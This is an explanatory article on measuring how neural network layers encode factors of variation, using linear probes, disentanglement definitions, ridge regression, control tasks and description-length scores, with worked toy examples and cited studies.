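# Linear probes and factorisation scores: tracking factors of variation through the layers of a neural network

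## What it means for a layer to keep factors apart

The data that a neural network processes vary in several independent ways. In an image, for example, an object can be further left or right, higher or lower, or in brighter or dimmer light. A layer of the network may keep these properties apart or blend them. A linear probe tests whether a weighted sum of the layer's numbers recovers a single property. A factorisation score tests whether different properties occupy different directions in the space of those numbers. Researchers can repeat either measurement at every layer to plot how the coding of a property changes with depth.

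A layer is a list of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer and passes it through a simple nonlinear function, commonly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation. For one input, the activations of all the units in a layer form a vector, which is the layer's representation of that input. A layer of 500 units therefore represents each input as a point in a 500-dimensional space, and the point moves when the input changes.

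A picture of 32 by 32 pixels, black except for one bright spot, contains 1,024 numbers, but the spot's column, x, and row, y, are enough to describe it. Properties like these, each of which can change while the others stay fixed, are called factors of variation. For natural photographs, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) lists pose, content, the location of objects and lighting conditions. The spot's two factors have 32 values each, so the possible pictures form a grid of 1,024 combinations. Training data rarely covers the whole of such a grid. If the training set leaves out every spot in a central block, it still contains spots in column 16 (near the top, say) and spots in row 16 (near the left edge, say), but none in both. Handling an unseen combination like this one correctly is called compositional generalisation.

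### Discarded, separate or mixed

When the spot moves one column to the right, a later layer's activations may not change at all. The layer is then invariant to x, and no layer that takes its input only from this one can recover the horizontal position. The activations may instead move along directions that vertical movement never uses, in which case the layer carries x and y in factorised, or disentangled, form. Or horizontal and vertical movement may push the activations along overlapping directions, in which case the layer still carries both factors but mixes them, and the representation is entangled. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses "factorised" and "disentangled" interchangeably and notes that the literature has no settled definition of either.

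Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, apply this division to monkey brains as well as artificial networks, and treat it as a matter of degree. A layer can weaken a factor's effect and also put what remains of it in separate directions, so invariance and factorisation can occur together, but they are not interchangeable. Lindsey and Issa used recordings from 128 sites in each of two areas of macaque visual cortex, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT). They rotated the average responses to the object classes so that the differences between classes fell more along the directions in which responses within a class already varied. The rotation did not change the amount of variation within or between classes, or the measured invariance, but a decoder's accuracy at naming the object class fell sharply in both areas.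 Because the rotation was applied to recorded data and not a living brain, the result shows what a readout could use, which may differ from what the monkey does use.

Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, distinguished disentangling from invariance by whether information is preserved. A factor that the current task does not need may still be worth keeping, because one often cannot tell in advance which variations will matter, and the same features may have to serve several tasks. They therefore advised disentangling as many factors as possible and discarding as little information as practical.

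### Separate directions without separate units

Suppose a layer has two units, the first with activation x and the second with activation y. Nobody would dispute that it keeps the factors apart. Now rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

h₁ = (x + y)/√2,  h₂ = (y − x)/√2

Each unit now responds to both coordinates, but the layer still keeps x and y apart, along directions that don't line up with the units. A step in x moves the activations along (1, −1)/√2 and a step in y moves them along (1, 1)/√2, which is perpendicular. The weighted sum (h₁ − h₂)/√2 returns x exactly. An experimenter who recorded from only one unit would miss this and conclude that the layer mixes the coordinates thoroughly. Neuroscientists say that such units have mixed selectivity, and Lindsey and Issa count populations of them as factorised as long as the directions for different factors stay apart.

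The definition that Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) propose in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* allows subspaces to have several dimensions and doesn't require them to line up with the units. In their example, a single object moves in four directions and changes colour in a grid world. A disentangled representation of this world splits into independent subspaces for horizontal position, vertical position and colour, so that changing one property leaves the other two subspaces unchanged.

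Other authors want more than this. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* describes each factor as occupying only a few dimensions of the representation, and *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) favours a readout that depends on only a few elements, because a learner facing a new task could then find the relevant ones quickly. The units also matter because, although the weighted sums in the next layer can undo a rotation, ReLU acts on units one at a time, so its effect on a code depends on how the code lines up with them.

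### Four questions about one factor

Claims that a layer "represents" or "separates" a factor tend to run together four questions:

- Is the factor present at all, in the sense that some function of the activations, however complicated, recovers it?
- Can a linear readout, meaning one fixed weighted sum, recover it?
- Does it occupy directions of its own?
- Does the same readout work whatever values the other factors take?

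A layer can contain a factor that a linear probe can't read. Suppose a layer has two units with activations x·y and y, where x is the spot's column and y is its row. Dividing the first activation by the second gives x, but no weighted sum of the two gives x in every row. If the spot stays in row 4, a weight of 1/4 on the first unit gives x exactly. In row 8, the same weight gives twice the correct value. An experimenter who tested only row 4 would wrongly conclude that the layer encodes x linearly.

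In the picture itself, by contrast, x is linearly readable but has hardly any directions of its own, at least when the spot is one pixel wide. Multiplying each pixel by its column number and adding the results gives x whichever row the spot is in, so one readout works for all values of y. But moving the spot from column 10 to column 11 changes one pair of pixels in row 5 and a different pair in row 20. Over the whole grid, horizontal and vertical moves each span 992 of the 1,024 dimensions, and the two spans overlap in 961.

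A layer can also keep factors apart even though a linear probe reads one of them poorly. For example, two units can place the column number x on a circle, with one carrying cos(2πx/32) and the other sin(2πx/32), while a third unit carries y. The column number then has a plane to itself, but the best weighted sum of the units accounts for only about 61 per cent of its variance, because columns 1 and 32 are next to each other on the circle.

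Vision researchers have long distinguished information that is present from information that a linear classifier can read. *Untangling invariant object recognition* (DiCarlo and Cox, 2007) compares the retina's responses to two faces, each seen in many poses, to two sheets of paper crumpled together. The sheets never touch, so the information that distinguishes the faces is present, but no flat plane can separate the sheets. DiCarlo and Cox report that simple linear classifiers could identify an object's category from the firing rates of about 200 neurons in inferior temporal (IT) cortex despite changes in position and size, but failed on an equally large simulated population from V1, the first visual area of the cortex. More powerful nonlinear classifiers added little on the IT data, which suggests that the linear classifiers succeeded mainly because of the format of the IT responses. *How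 Does the Brain Solve Visual Object Recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012) makes the general point that later stages cannot create information about the image but can reformat it until a weighted sum is enough to read it.

To test whether one readout works across conditions, researchers fit it under some conditions and try it under others. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, used this test as their working definition of an abstract variable in recordings from monkeys. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, for example, a linear decoder learned to distinguish two task contexts using responses to blue and green stimuli and was then tested on responses to pink and khaki ones. Late in the animals' training, the decoder worked across colour pairs. Single neurons changed in the same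 way. Early in training, their context preference in one colour pair did not predict their preference in the other (r = −0.15, not significant), but by the end it did (r = 0.37).

### A formal definition, and how little it excludes

Liang and colleagues define factorisation in two steps. Write α(x, y) for the vector of a layer's D activations when the spot is at (x, y). In the linear version, the layer is factorised if some invertible matrix U gives

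U α(x, y) = [β₁(x), β₂(y)]

where β₁ is a block of coordinates that depends only on x, and β₂ a block that depends only on y. The rotated pair of units passes. So does a pair in which the directions for x and y lean towards each other, because an invertible matrix need not preserve angles. Leaning has a price all the same. In a simulation, Lindsey and Issa sheared a square arrangement of two binary variables into a parallelogram. A flat boundary could still separate the values of each variable, but with noisy data and few training examples the classifiers did worse.

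The general version replaces the matrix with any invertible map T from the D-dimensional space to itself, and requires every coordinate of T(α(x, y)) to depend on one factor only. This definition accepts curved codes as well as rotated ones, but it also accepts almost any other code. If a layer has at least two units and gives each of the 1,024 spots its own activation vector, some invertible map sends those 1,024 vectors to a grid with x along one axis and y along another. The layer therefore counts as factorised, however irregular the original arrangement was. The code made of x·y and y passes, and so does the raw picture. A layer that has lost x completely and kept y also passes, because the definition doesn't require the x block to vary.

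Higgins and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in part of their own definition. They require each change in the world to correspond to a transformation of the representation, but such transformations always exist when the mapping from world to representation is one-to-one. Their definition can therefore rule out a one-to-one mapping only by requiring separate subspaces. Liang and colleagues have to rely on their measurements, which are much stricter than the general definition: a linear probe, and a score based on the angle between small steps in x and y.

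The general definition excludes a layer that gives the same activations for different combinations of factor values. For example, a single unit carrying x + y has activation 10 for a spot at (3, 7) and also for a spot at (5, 5), so the spot's position can't be recovered from the activation. Liang and colleagues therefore distinguish reversible from irreversible mixing. If a step mixes the factors but has an inverse, they can still be separated in principle. Pooling (merging several positions or channels into one), clipping, and reducing a layer to fewer dimensions have no inverse, and can make the factors impossible to separate afterward.

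Clipping can remove information about the factors in one part of the picture and preserve it in another. Applying ReLU to the rotated pair above sets the unit h₂ = (y − x)/√2 to zero wherever x is at least as large as y, so only the sum x + y can be recovered in that half of the picture, while both coordinates can still be recovered in the other half. If the layer had carried x and y in separate units, both positive, the same ReLU would have changed nothing.

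However, an irreversible step does not always entangle factors. Averaging pixels in blocks of four loses the exact position of a one-pixel spot, but keeps a coarser row and column that are still separable. If the spot has blurred edges, the step may lose nothing, because the spot spreads over several blocks and their relative brightness fixes its position. The effect depends on whether the step merges activations that the network's actual inputs produce. Higgins and colleagues similarly disregard the parts of the representation space that no state of the world reaches.

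Partial factorisation lies between full separation and full mixing. If the spot also varies in brightness, a layer might hold brightness in one block and both coordinates in another. Liang and colleagues expect some benefit from this, since later layers can reuse the position block at any brightness. Partial factorisation is sometimes the best available result. Higgins and colleagues give the example of an object rotating in three dimensions. A quarter turn about one axis followed by a quarter turn about another ends differently if the order changes, so the three rotations cannot have independent subspaces and must share one.

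### Where the concern came from

The term "untangling" comes from a 2007 article by DiCarlo and Cox. They proposed that the brain flattens the sheet of views belonging to each object and lines the sheets up with one another, so that one plane can separate the objects while another direction still gives the pose. They were arguing against a textbook picture of the visual system, in which the ideal IT neuron responds to an object's identity regardless of its position, size and pose. A population of such neurons would collapse all views of one object to a single point.

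Machine learning researchers arrived at a similar goal in a different way. Higgins and colleagues trace the idea of a learned code with one feature per factor back at least to Jürgen Schmidhuber, and say that the word "disentangling" came much later. Much of the idea's appeal was that it could help a network handle new combinations of factors. Bengio and colleagues assumed that most of what a system learns about one factor holds across many settings of the others. If so, a network that has learned about column 16 and row 16 separately should be able to handle a spot where they cross.

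The evidence for that hope is mixed. Liang and colleagues cite some studies that found disentangled representations improved data efficiency and others that found no advantage or even harm. They also cite Montero and colleagues, who concluded that a model's ability to combine factors in new ways is largely unrelated to how disentangled its representations are. Most of this research scored a single layer, usually a narrow one in the middle of the network, so even a good score doesn't show what later layers do with the separated factors. Liang and colleagues therefore built a spot-drawing network that receives x and y already separated, so that any mixing must happen after the input.

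## Training a linear probe at every layer

Linear probes are one way to find out what later layers do with separated factors. Alain and Bengio introduced them for image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), and researchers now use much the same method for continuous factors such as position.

### The recipe

The experimenter first chooses inputs that cover the grid of factor values. For the spot pictures, these include every row and column in many different pairings. Poorly chosen inputs can invalidate the results. If all the spots lay on the diagonal, where x = y, a probe could predict the column perfectly from a layer that carried only the row.

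The network's weights stay frozen while the probe trains, because adjusting them would improve the layer the probe is meant to measure. The experimenter runs every input through the network once and saves each layer's activations, which takes disk space but makes training the probes faster. With ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images a second through the network, but read the saved activations of about 6,000 a second.

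A layer's activations don't always come as a single vector. A convolutional layer, the standard kind in image networks, applies the same small filters across the image, and each filter produces a two-dimensional map of activations called a channel. The experimenter can flatten the maps into one long vector or average each map into a single number. Language models produce a vector for every token (a word or part of a word). *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) probes the Llama-2 models for the latitude and longitude of named places, using only the vector at the last token of each name. *From Text to Space* (2025), a study of language models in a grid world, averages the vectors of all the input tokens instead.

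For each layer, the experimenter now has a table A with one row per input and one column per unit. The next step is to standardise it, by subtracting each unit's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. For a continuous factor, the usual probe is then a ridge regression. If Y holds the factor's values minus their mean, ridge regression finds the weights W that minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

and the solution is

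Ŵ = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

where I is the identity matrix. The first term to minimise is the squared prediction error, and the second is a penalty on large weights. With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares. A positive λ makes it harder for the probe to fit accidents of the data, and it also gives the formula a unique answer when the layer has more units than there are inputs. For a categorical factor, such as an object's type, logistic regression takes the place of ridge regression and returns a probability for each category.

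The score for a continuous factor is

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where yᵢ is the true value for input i, ŷᵢ is the probe's prediction and ȳ is the mean. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the mean scores 0. On new data the score can fall below 0, since a badly fitted probe can do worse than the mean.

Both sums should be computed on inputs that were not used to fit the probe, because a regression with more weights than examples can usually match any target exactly, including random numbers. *From Text to Space* reports 192 linear regressions, one for each combination of 32 layers and six ways of describing the grid world, and all of them had an R² of 1.0 on the training data. A plot of those scores by layer would have been flat, whatever the layers contained.

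Standardising matters because the penalty acts on weights, and a unit with small activations needs a large weight. Suppose a unit's activation equals x, for 300 values of x spread evenly between −1 and 1, and λ is 100. The penalty halves the weight, and R² is 0.75. If the activation is x/10 instead, R² falls to 0.02 under the same penalty, although the unit contains the same information. After standardisation, both versions score 0.94. Without this step, an experimenter could mistake a layer with small activations for one that no longer encodes the factor.

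*Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026), which uses the layers of image models to predict brain responses, follows the remaining steps carefully. It computes the means and standard deviations from the fitting data alone. It picks the penalty from 20 values between 100 and 100 million by five-fold cross-validation, which fits the probe on four-fifths of the data, tests it on the remaining fifth, and repeats this until each fifth has been used for testing. It chooses the layer using separate validation images, then uses the final probe once to predict responses to the reporting images. Choosing the layer on separate data matters when a researcher wants to report a single best layer, because the highest of many noisy scores is probably high partly by luck.

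Plotting the held-out score against depth gives the probe curve. Gurnee and Tegmark's curves rose through the first half of the layers and levelled off. The height of a curve is hard to interpret without controls, such as the same probe on an untrained network. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), a probe for the latitude of Manhattan street intersections had an R² of 0.988 in a trained model and 0.534 in a randomly initialised one.

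### Layers small enough to score by hand

A probe without a penalty can have an R² of 1 for x even when no unit encodes x alone. In a layer with two units, x + y and x − y, much like the rotated pair in the previous section, half the sum of the units is x and half their difference is y, so the probe scores 1 for both factors. A perfect score is also possible when the two factors have nearly the same direction. If the units are x + y and x + 0.9y, the score is still 1 for both factors, although a step in x and a step in y move the activations in directions only three degrees apart. Noisy activations or a penalty would lower the scores.

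Now take a single unit with activation h = max(0, x), where x is uniform between −1 and 1. The ReLU has erased every difference between positions in the left half of the range. With one unit, R² is the squared covariance of x and h divided by the product of their variances. The covariance is 1/6 and the variances are 1/3 and 5/48, so

R² = (1/36) / (1/3 × 5/48) = 0.8

The best linear fit is 1.6h − 0.4, which predicts −0.4 for every position in the left half. An unrestricted readout could reach an R² of only 0.875, by predicting the right half exactly and −0.5 everywhere else. R² stays high because much of the variance in x is the difference between left and right, which the unit still encodes. A probe can therefore reach an R² of 0.8 on a layer that represents half of the positions identically.

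If the unit carries x² instead, R² is 0. The activation determines the distance from the centre exactly, but it is the same for positions equally far to the left and right, so the best-fitting line is flat. This score depends on the inputs. With only positions between 0 and 1, the same unit would have scored 0.94, because x² rises steadily over that range and a straight line fits it well.

### Why the curve can rise when information cannot

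In a plain feedforward network, each layer computes its activations from the previous layer alone. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no layer can therefore hold more information about the input x than the layer before it. Alain and Bengio concluded that, in Shannon's sense of information, going deeper can only destroy it. They give the example of a photograph of a lion printed as a page of raw computer code. The code contains all the information in the photograph, but nobody could recognise the lion from it in time to escape.

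A linear probe's R² can rise from one layer to the next even when the later layer adds no information, because the probe can use only some of the information in a layer. Suppose the factor is |x|, the spot's distance from the centre line, and a layer has one unit, whose output is x. If the spot's positions are spread symmetrically about the line, the best linear fit to |x| is flat and R² is 0. The next layer has two units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Their sum is |x|, so R² for |x| rises to 1. Their difference is x, so R² for x stays at 1.

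The jump in the probe's score depends on the ReLU. A layer that only takes weighted sums can't raise the score of an unpenalised probe trained on enough data, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum of the original activations. If the probe is penalised or trained on few examples, even a linear layer can change the score by rescaling the activations.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define usable information as how much the best predictor in an allowed family improves when it has access to the activations. If the family contains every possible function, this is Shannon's mutual information, and the data processing inequality holds. If it contains only linear predictors with a fixed spread of error, usable information is R² multiplied by the variance of the factor. That variance is the same at every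 layer when the inputs are the same, so a probe's R² curve shows linearly usable information up to a constant factor. For restricted families the inequality fails, and processing can create usable information. Xu and colleagues compare this to decrypting an intercepted message, which adds no information in Shannon's sense but makes the message far more useful to its reader.

Even where the curve falls, the layer may still carry the factor in a form that a linear probe can't read, as the units x·y and y did in the previous section.

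### Alain and Bengio's experiments

Alain and Bengio's probe is a classifier,

f(h) = softmax(Wh + b)

where h is the layer's activations, W and b are the probe's weights and offsets, and the softmax function turns the results into class probabilities. They trained each probe to minimise cross-entropy, which penalises low probability on the correct class. The problem is convex, meaning that it has no false minima for the training to get stuck in, so a bad score should reflect the layer and not an unlucky fit. They thought it premature to use probes with several layers of their own, which would lose this property.

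Alain and Bengio first tried the probes on an untrained network. It had 32 layers of 128 units, with random weights and a leaky ReLU, which halves negative values instead of setting them to zero. The inputs were random vectors of 128 numbers, in two classes that a flat boundary separated perfectly. Averaged over 100 runs, the probes made almost no errors on the raw input, but their error rate climbed towards chance, 50 per cent, in the deepest layers. They described the signal as mangled. A leaky ReLU is invertible, and a random square matrix almost certainly is too, so in exact arithmetic no layer lost any information, even though the classes became harder for a linear probe to read.

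Layers with random weights can also lower a probe's error. Alain and Bengio trained probes on a small convolutional network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, placing them before and after every convolution, activation function and pooling step. Before the network was trained, the probes' test error fell from 8 per cent to 2 per cent across its layers, with the largest drop at the first ReLU. The error had room to fall because the raw digits, unlike the toy classes, were not perfectly separable at the input. After ten passes through the training data, the error fell at every step except for a small kink before one activation function. Someone who saw only the trained network's results might have credited all of the improvement to training.

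The same pattern appeared in larger networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In ResNet-50, the probes' error on validation images fell from 99 per cent at the input to 31 per cent near the output. In Inception v3, which has parallel branches, linear separability rose with depth almost without interruption. In an early version of the paper, Alain and Bengio reported that training about 20 probes for every saved copy of an Inception model was impossible in practice. They later managed it by giving each probe a random subset of a layer's activations.

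Alain and Bengio attributed the steady rise to the last layer, because training forces the final representation to suit a linear classifier and the earlier layers gradually become more suited to one too. Later evidence fits this account. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers* (2023) also reports higher separability nearer the output. In its experiments, layer-by-layer pretraining without class labels did not make the layers more linearly separable, but separability improved quickly once training with labels began.

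This explanation applies to the label the network learns to output. It doesn't imply that probe scores will rise for a property that is irrelevant to the task or already linearly decodable from the input. In Liang and colleagues' network, x and y are the inputs, so the probe scores for x and y have little room to rise. These scores decline with depth.

Alain and Bengio also wanted to use probes to find faults in networks. They built a network for MNIST with 128 layers of 128 units, and ordinary training failed on it. Adding an extra classifier with its own training signal after every 16 layers made the network trainable. Probes showed that the error at a layer usually fell only after it had fallen at the layer before.

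In another version, they ran a shortcut from the input straight to layer 64. They hoped the network would first learn to use its second half and later start using the first half too. The network did learn, and its training loss showed no problem. But the probes showed that the network was bypassing layers 1 to 63, which carried no useful signal even after long training, although their weights weren't zero.

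### Choices that change the curve

#### Factors that run in a circle

An object rotated by 359 degrees looks almost the same as one rotated by 1 degree, but a probe that predicts the angle as a number has to place them at opposite ends of its range. Predicting the sine and cosine of the angle instead avoids this problem. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, did this for days of the week in language models. They gave each day a number α and fitted a linear map from the activations to the point (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7). If a layer spaced the seven days evenly around a circle, this probe would score 1, but a probe for the day's number would score only 0.66. Their weekday task had only 49 prompts, so to avoid overfitting they first reduced each layer's activations to their top five principal components, the directions in which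 the activations vary most.

The experimenter also has to know the circle's period. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) fits sine and cosine probes with specified periods at each layer, and concludes that the language model Llama handles cyclic concepts through base-10 addition. A probe for months that allowed only a period of 12 could miss part of such a representation.

A probe fitted at one layer may not work at another, so the method is to fit a new one at each layer. Engels and colleagues fitted a weekday probe at layer 8 of Mistral 7B and used it to edit the model's activations. Edits at layer 8 strongly shifted the model's answers, but edits at layer 6 had almost no effect. A circle they had found by a different method did carry over, so the failure may be partly due to the fitted probe rather than to a change in how the model represents weekdays.

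#### Regression or classification

A probe can treat the spot's column as a number to predict (regression) or as one of 32 categories (classification), and the two can give very different results. On the circular column code from the previous section, regression has an R² of about 0.61, but a linear classifier can name all 32 columns correctly because each point on the circle lies furthest out in its own direction. Conversely, predictions that always miss by one column have an R² of 0.988, but a classifier with the same errors would have an accuracy of zero. Regression suits questions about how precisely a layer carries position, while classification suits factors with no natural order. You can't always tell from a paper's terminology which one the researchers used. Liang and colleagues, for example, call their probes linear classifiers but score them with R².

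Even within regression, it matters how success is measured. Gurnee and Tegmark reduced the Llama-2 activations to a few principal components, then gradually added more. As they did, the rank correlation between true and predicted values rose much faster than R². Rank correlation depends only on the order of the predicted places or dates, while R² also depends on the distances between them, and predicting those distances seems to require more of the layer's directions.

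#### Pooling over space

For a picture of one bright pixel, averaging over the whole image gives the same value wherever the pixel is, so a probe for x scores 0 on the pooled picture and 1 on the flattened one. In later layers of trained convolutional networks, position often survives pooling because it also affects how strongly channels respond. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, found a surprising amount of absolute position information in commonly used networks and traced much of it to the zeros that these networks add around the edges of an image, which the filters can detect. A channel that responds more strongly near the left edge will have a higher average when the object is on the left.

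Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, tested this by placing a small photograph in one cell of a black grid and training a network to identify the cell from channel averages alone. The network was correct every time on grids of up to 7 by 7 cells. When they shuffled the averages before the final layer, accuracy on the largest grid fell to 21 per cent, so position depended on which channel had which average. They could also recover location from a frozen ResNet-18 trained only to classify ImageNet photographs. For that network, their readout took weighted sums of channels at each point and then averaged over space. Both operations are linear, so the readout is equivalent to a linear probe on the pooled channels.

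A pooled probe can detect position only if position affects the mix of channel activations, while a flattened probe can also use where in the map each channel responds. Switching between them partway through a network could cause a jump in the curve that doesn't reflect a difference between the layers.

#### Layers of unequal width

Wider layers give a probe more weights to fit. The convolutional network of Liang and colleagues takes 56 input numbers and has layers of 64 maps, which contain 3,136 activations even when each map is only 7 by 7. The output image has 784 pixels, so a probing set with one spot per pixel has only 784 examples. An unpenalised probe on such a layer could generally fit any target perfectly, so a probe's held-out score would depend heavily on the penalty and the number of examples.

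For Inception v3, Alain and Bengio gave each probe 1,000 randomly chosen activations from its layer. That was a quarter of the activations in a layer with about 4,000, but only about one in 400 in a layer with 426,320. They said that this was unfair to the wide layers and that they knew of no simple fair solution, although 13 of the 17 layers they probed had more than 100,000 activations and were roughly comparable. Pooling also reduces the width, but it discards where in each map the activity occurred.

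Reducing every layer to the same number of principal components gives every probe the same number of weights, but it biases the results towards factors that cause large changes in the activations. If one unit carries 100y and another carries x, with x and y independent and equally variable, the first principal component is y. A probe restricted to that component scores 0 for x, while a probe on both units would score 1. Standardising the units first gives the two factors equal variance, but then chance determines which one the first component captures.

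## Testing what a probe score means

A probe can reach an R² of 0.95 for the spot's column on very different layers. The layer may encode the column along its own direction, or it may have so many units that a probe could have learned almost any labelling of the pictures. The probe may fail on new pairings of column and row, or it may read something that later layers don't use. A low score is ambiguous too, as the example of the units x·y and y showed. Researchers can test for all of these possibilities, and most of the tests need only the saved activations.

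### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own learning. They studied ELMo, a language model whose two layers give each word a vector that depends on its sentence. Their probes predicted which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had. They also built a control task, in which every distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "chair" might be tagged as a past-tense verb throughout. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can predict them in new sentences only by identifying the word and outputting the tag it learned for that word. Selectivity is accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus accuracy on the control task.

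On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was therefore far better at memorising but hardly any better at the task. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to constrain probes, didn't help.

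The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The larger one often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe combined separate signs that the word was plural and that it was a name, and so made a distinction that ELMo itself may not make.

Continuous factors need a different control. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which probes language models for geography, shuffles the target values among the examples, repeats this ten times, and reports

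probe error reduction = 1 − (error on the real targets) / (error on the shuffled targets)

This ratio can overstate how well a probe performs. If overfitting raises the control's squared error to 1.5 times the factor's variance, an R² of 0.4 becomes an error reduction of 0.6. Shuffling example by example also leaves no rule to memorise, so the control fails on new examples however wide the layer is. The control can reveal test data that has leaked into the fitting set, but it is a poor measure of the probe's capacity.

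A closer equivalent of Hewitt and Liang's control gives each of the 32 columns a random new number, used for every spot in that column. If a layer has one unit that carries x, the expected R² for the scrambled numbers is 1/31, about 0.03. On the raw picture, a probe can score 1 by weighting each pixel by its column's scrambled number. A probe can score 1 for the real column number from either the unit or the raw picture, but only the unit puts the columns in order.

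*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. When every spot lies on the diagonal, the row-only layer from the previous section scores 1 for the column and about 0.03 for the scrambled columns. The control rules out memorising, but the probe is still predicting the column from the row.

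Shuffling labels within groups deals with this problem when the experimenter knows the confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The paper therefore uses two controls, trained with the same penalty as the real probes. One gives all states at a position the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the shuffled-label control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure.

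*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks, that accuracy on random labels reflects the probe alone. Its probe prompts the language model for the property instead of fitting a classifier to the activations, and it scored 74.48 per cent on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The scrambled columns are another reason for doubt, since the same linear probe scores 0.03 on one code and 1 on another, which means that selectivity describes the probe and the layer together.

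### Untrained networks and the cost of learning

For an untrained baseline, the experimenter repeats the measurement on copies of the network with random weights, keeping the architecture, inputs and probing procedure the same. The experimenter draws several sets of weights in case one is unusual, then compares the trained and untrained scores at each layer. The difference is what training added to the score. The rest of the score comes from the inputs and the architecture, and it can be large, as with the Manhattan street map in the previous section.

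The result depends on which weights the experimenter randomises. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and passed them through an untrained network, so their baseline had word identity but had learned nothing from context. These are their linear probe's results, in per cent, with the accuracy on random tags worked out from the other two columns:

| Representation | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
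|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Probes on ELMo's second layer are barely more accurate than probes on untrained layers with random weights, and the larger probe is slightly less accurate (97.0 against 97.1). But word identity seems harder to read from the second layer. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the untrained layers rely on word identity, while probes on the second layer have to use something closer to part of speech. If they are right, the small fall in accuracy between ELMo's two layers is misleading, and similarly small differences in other probe curves may be too.

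Hewitt and Liang also describe an experiment by Zhang and Bowman (2018) in which probes on untrained networks did almost as well as probes on trained ones. When the probes had fewer examples to learn from, those on trained networks did clearly better. The amount of data a probe needs is therefore informative, and Voita and Titov (2020) turned it into a score in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*.

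Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have a layer's activations, but only the sender has the labels. She wants to transmit them in as few bits as possible. She sends a first block of labels without any help from the activations, and both sides train the same probe on it. The probe's predictions then determine the cost of the next block, since a label with predicted probability p costs −log₂ p bits. After each block, both sides retrain on everything sent so far. With K classes and blocks that end at examples t₁, t₂ and so on, the description length is

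L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

where pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples gives to the true labels of the next block.

With 32 columns, encoding each label without a probe takes 5 bits. Suppose there are 1,000 labels. On one layer, the probe learns the columns from the first 100 examples, and each later label takes half a bit. On another layer, the probe doesn't help until it has seen 500 examples, after which each label also takes half a bit. The totals are 950 and 2,750 bits, although both probes end with the same accuracy.

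Voita and Titov applied the method to Hewitt and Liang's tasks. Random tags needed much longer codes than real ones, even when flexible probes predicted both with similar accuracy. Code length also depended less on the probe's settings than accuracy did. For a continuous factor, the probe can predict a normal distribution instead of class probabilities. It then saves about −½ log₂(1 − R²) bits per example compared with always predicting the mean, or 1 bit at an R² of 0.75.

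### Combinations the probe has not seen

If the data contain several copies of each spot picture at slightly different brightness, a random split puts copies of the same picture in both the fitting set and the test set, and a linear probe on the raw pixels scores close to 1 for the column. If we instead withhold every spot in a central block of 8 by 8 positions, the pixels in that block are black in all the fitting data. The probe learns nothing about them and predicts the mean column for every withheld spot, so R² in the block is 0, although each of its columns and rows appeared in the fitting data. A single readout works everywhere on the grid, but a probe fitted to only part of the grid can't recover it.

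Scores inside and outside a block are not directly comparable, because the column's variance is 85.25 over the full grid but only 5.25 within the block. A probe that is always off by one column has an R² of 0.988 on the grid but only 0.81 in the block. Reporting the error in columns avoids this problem.

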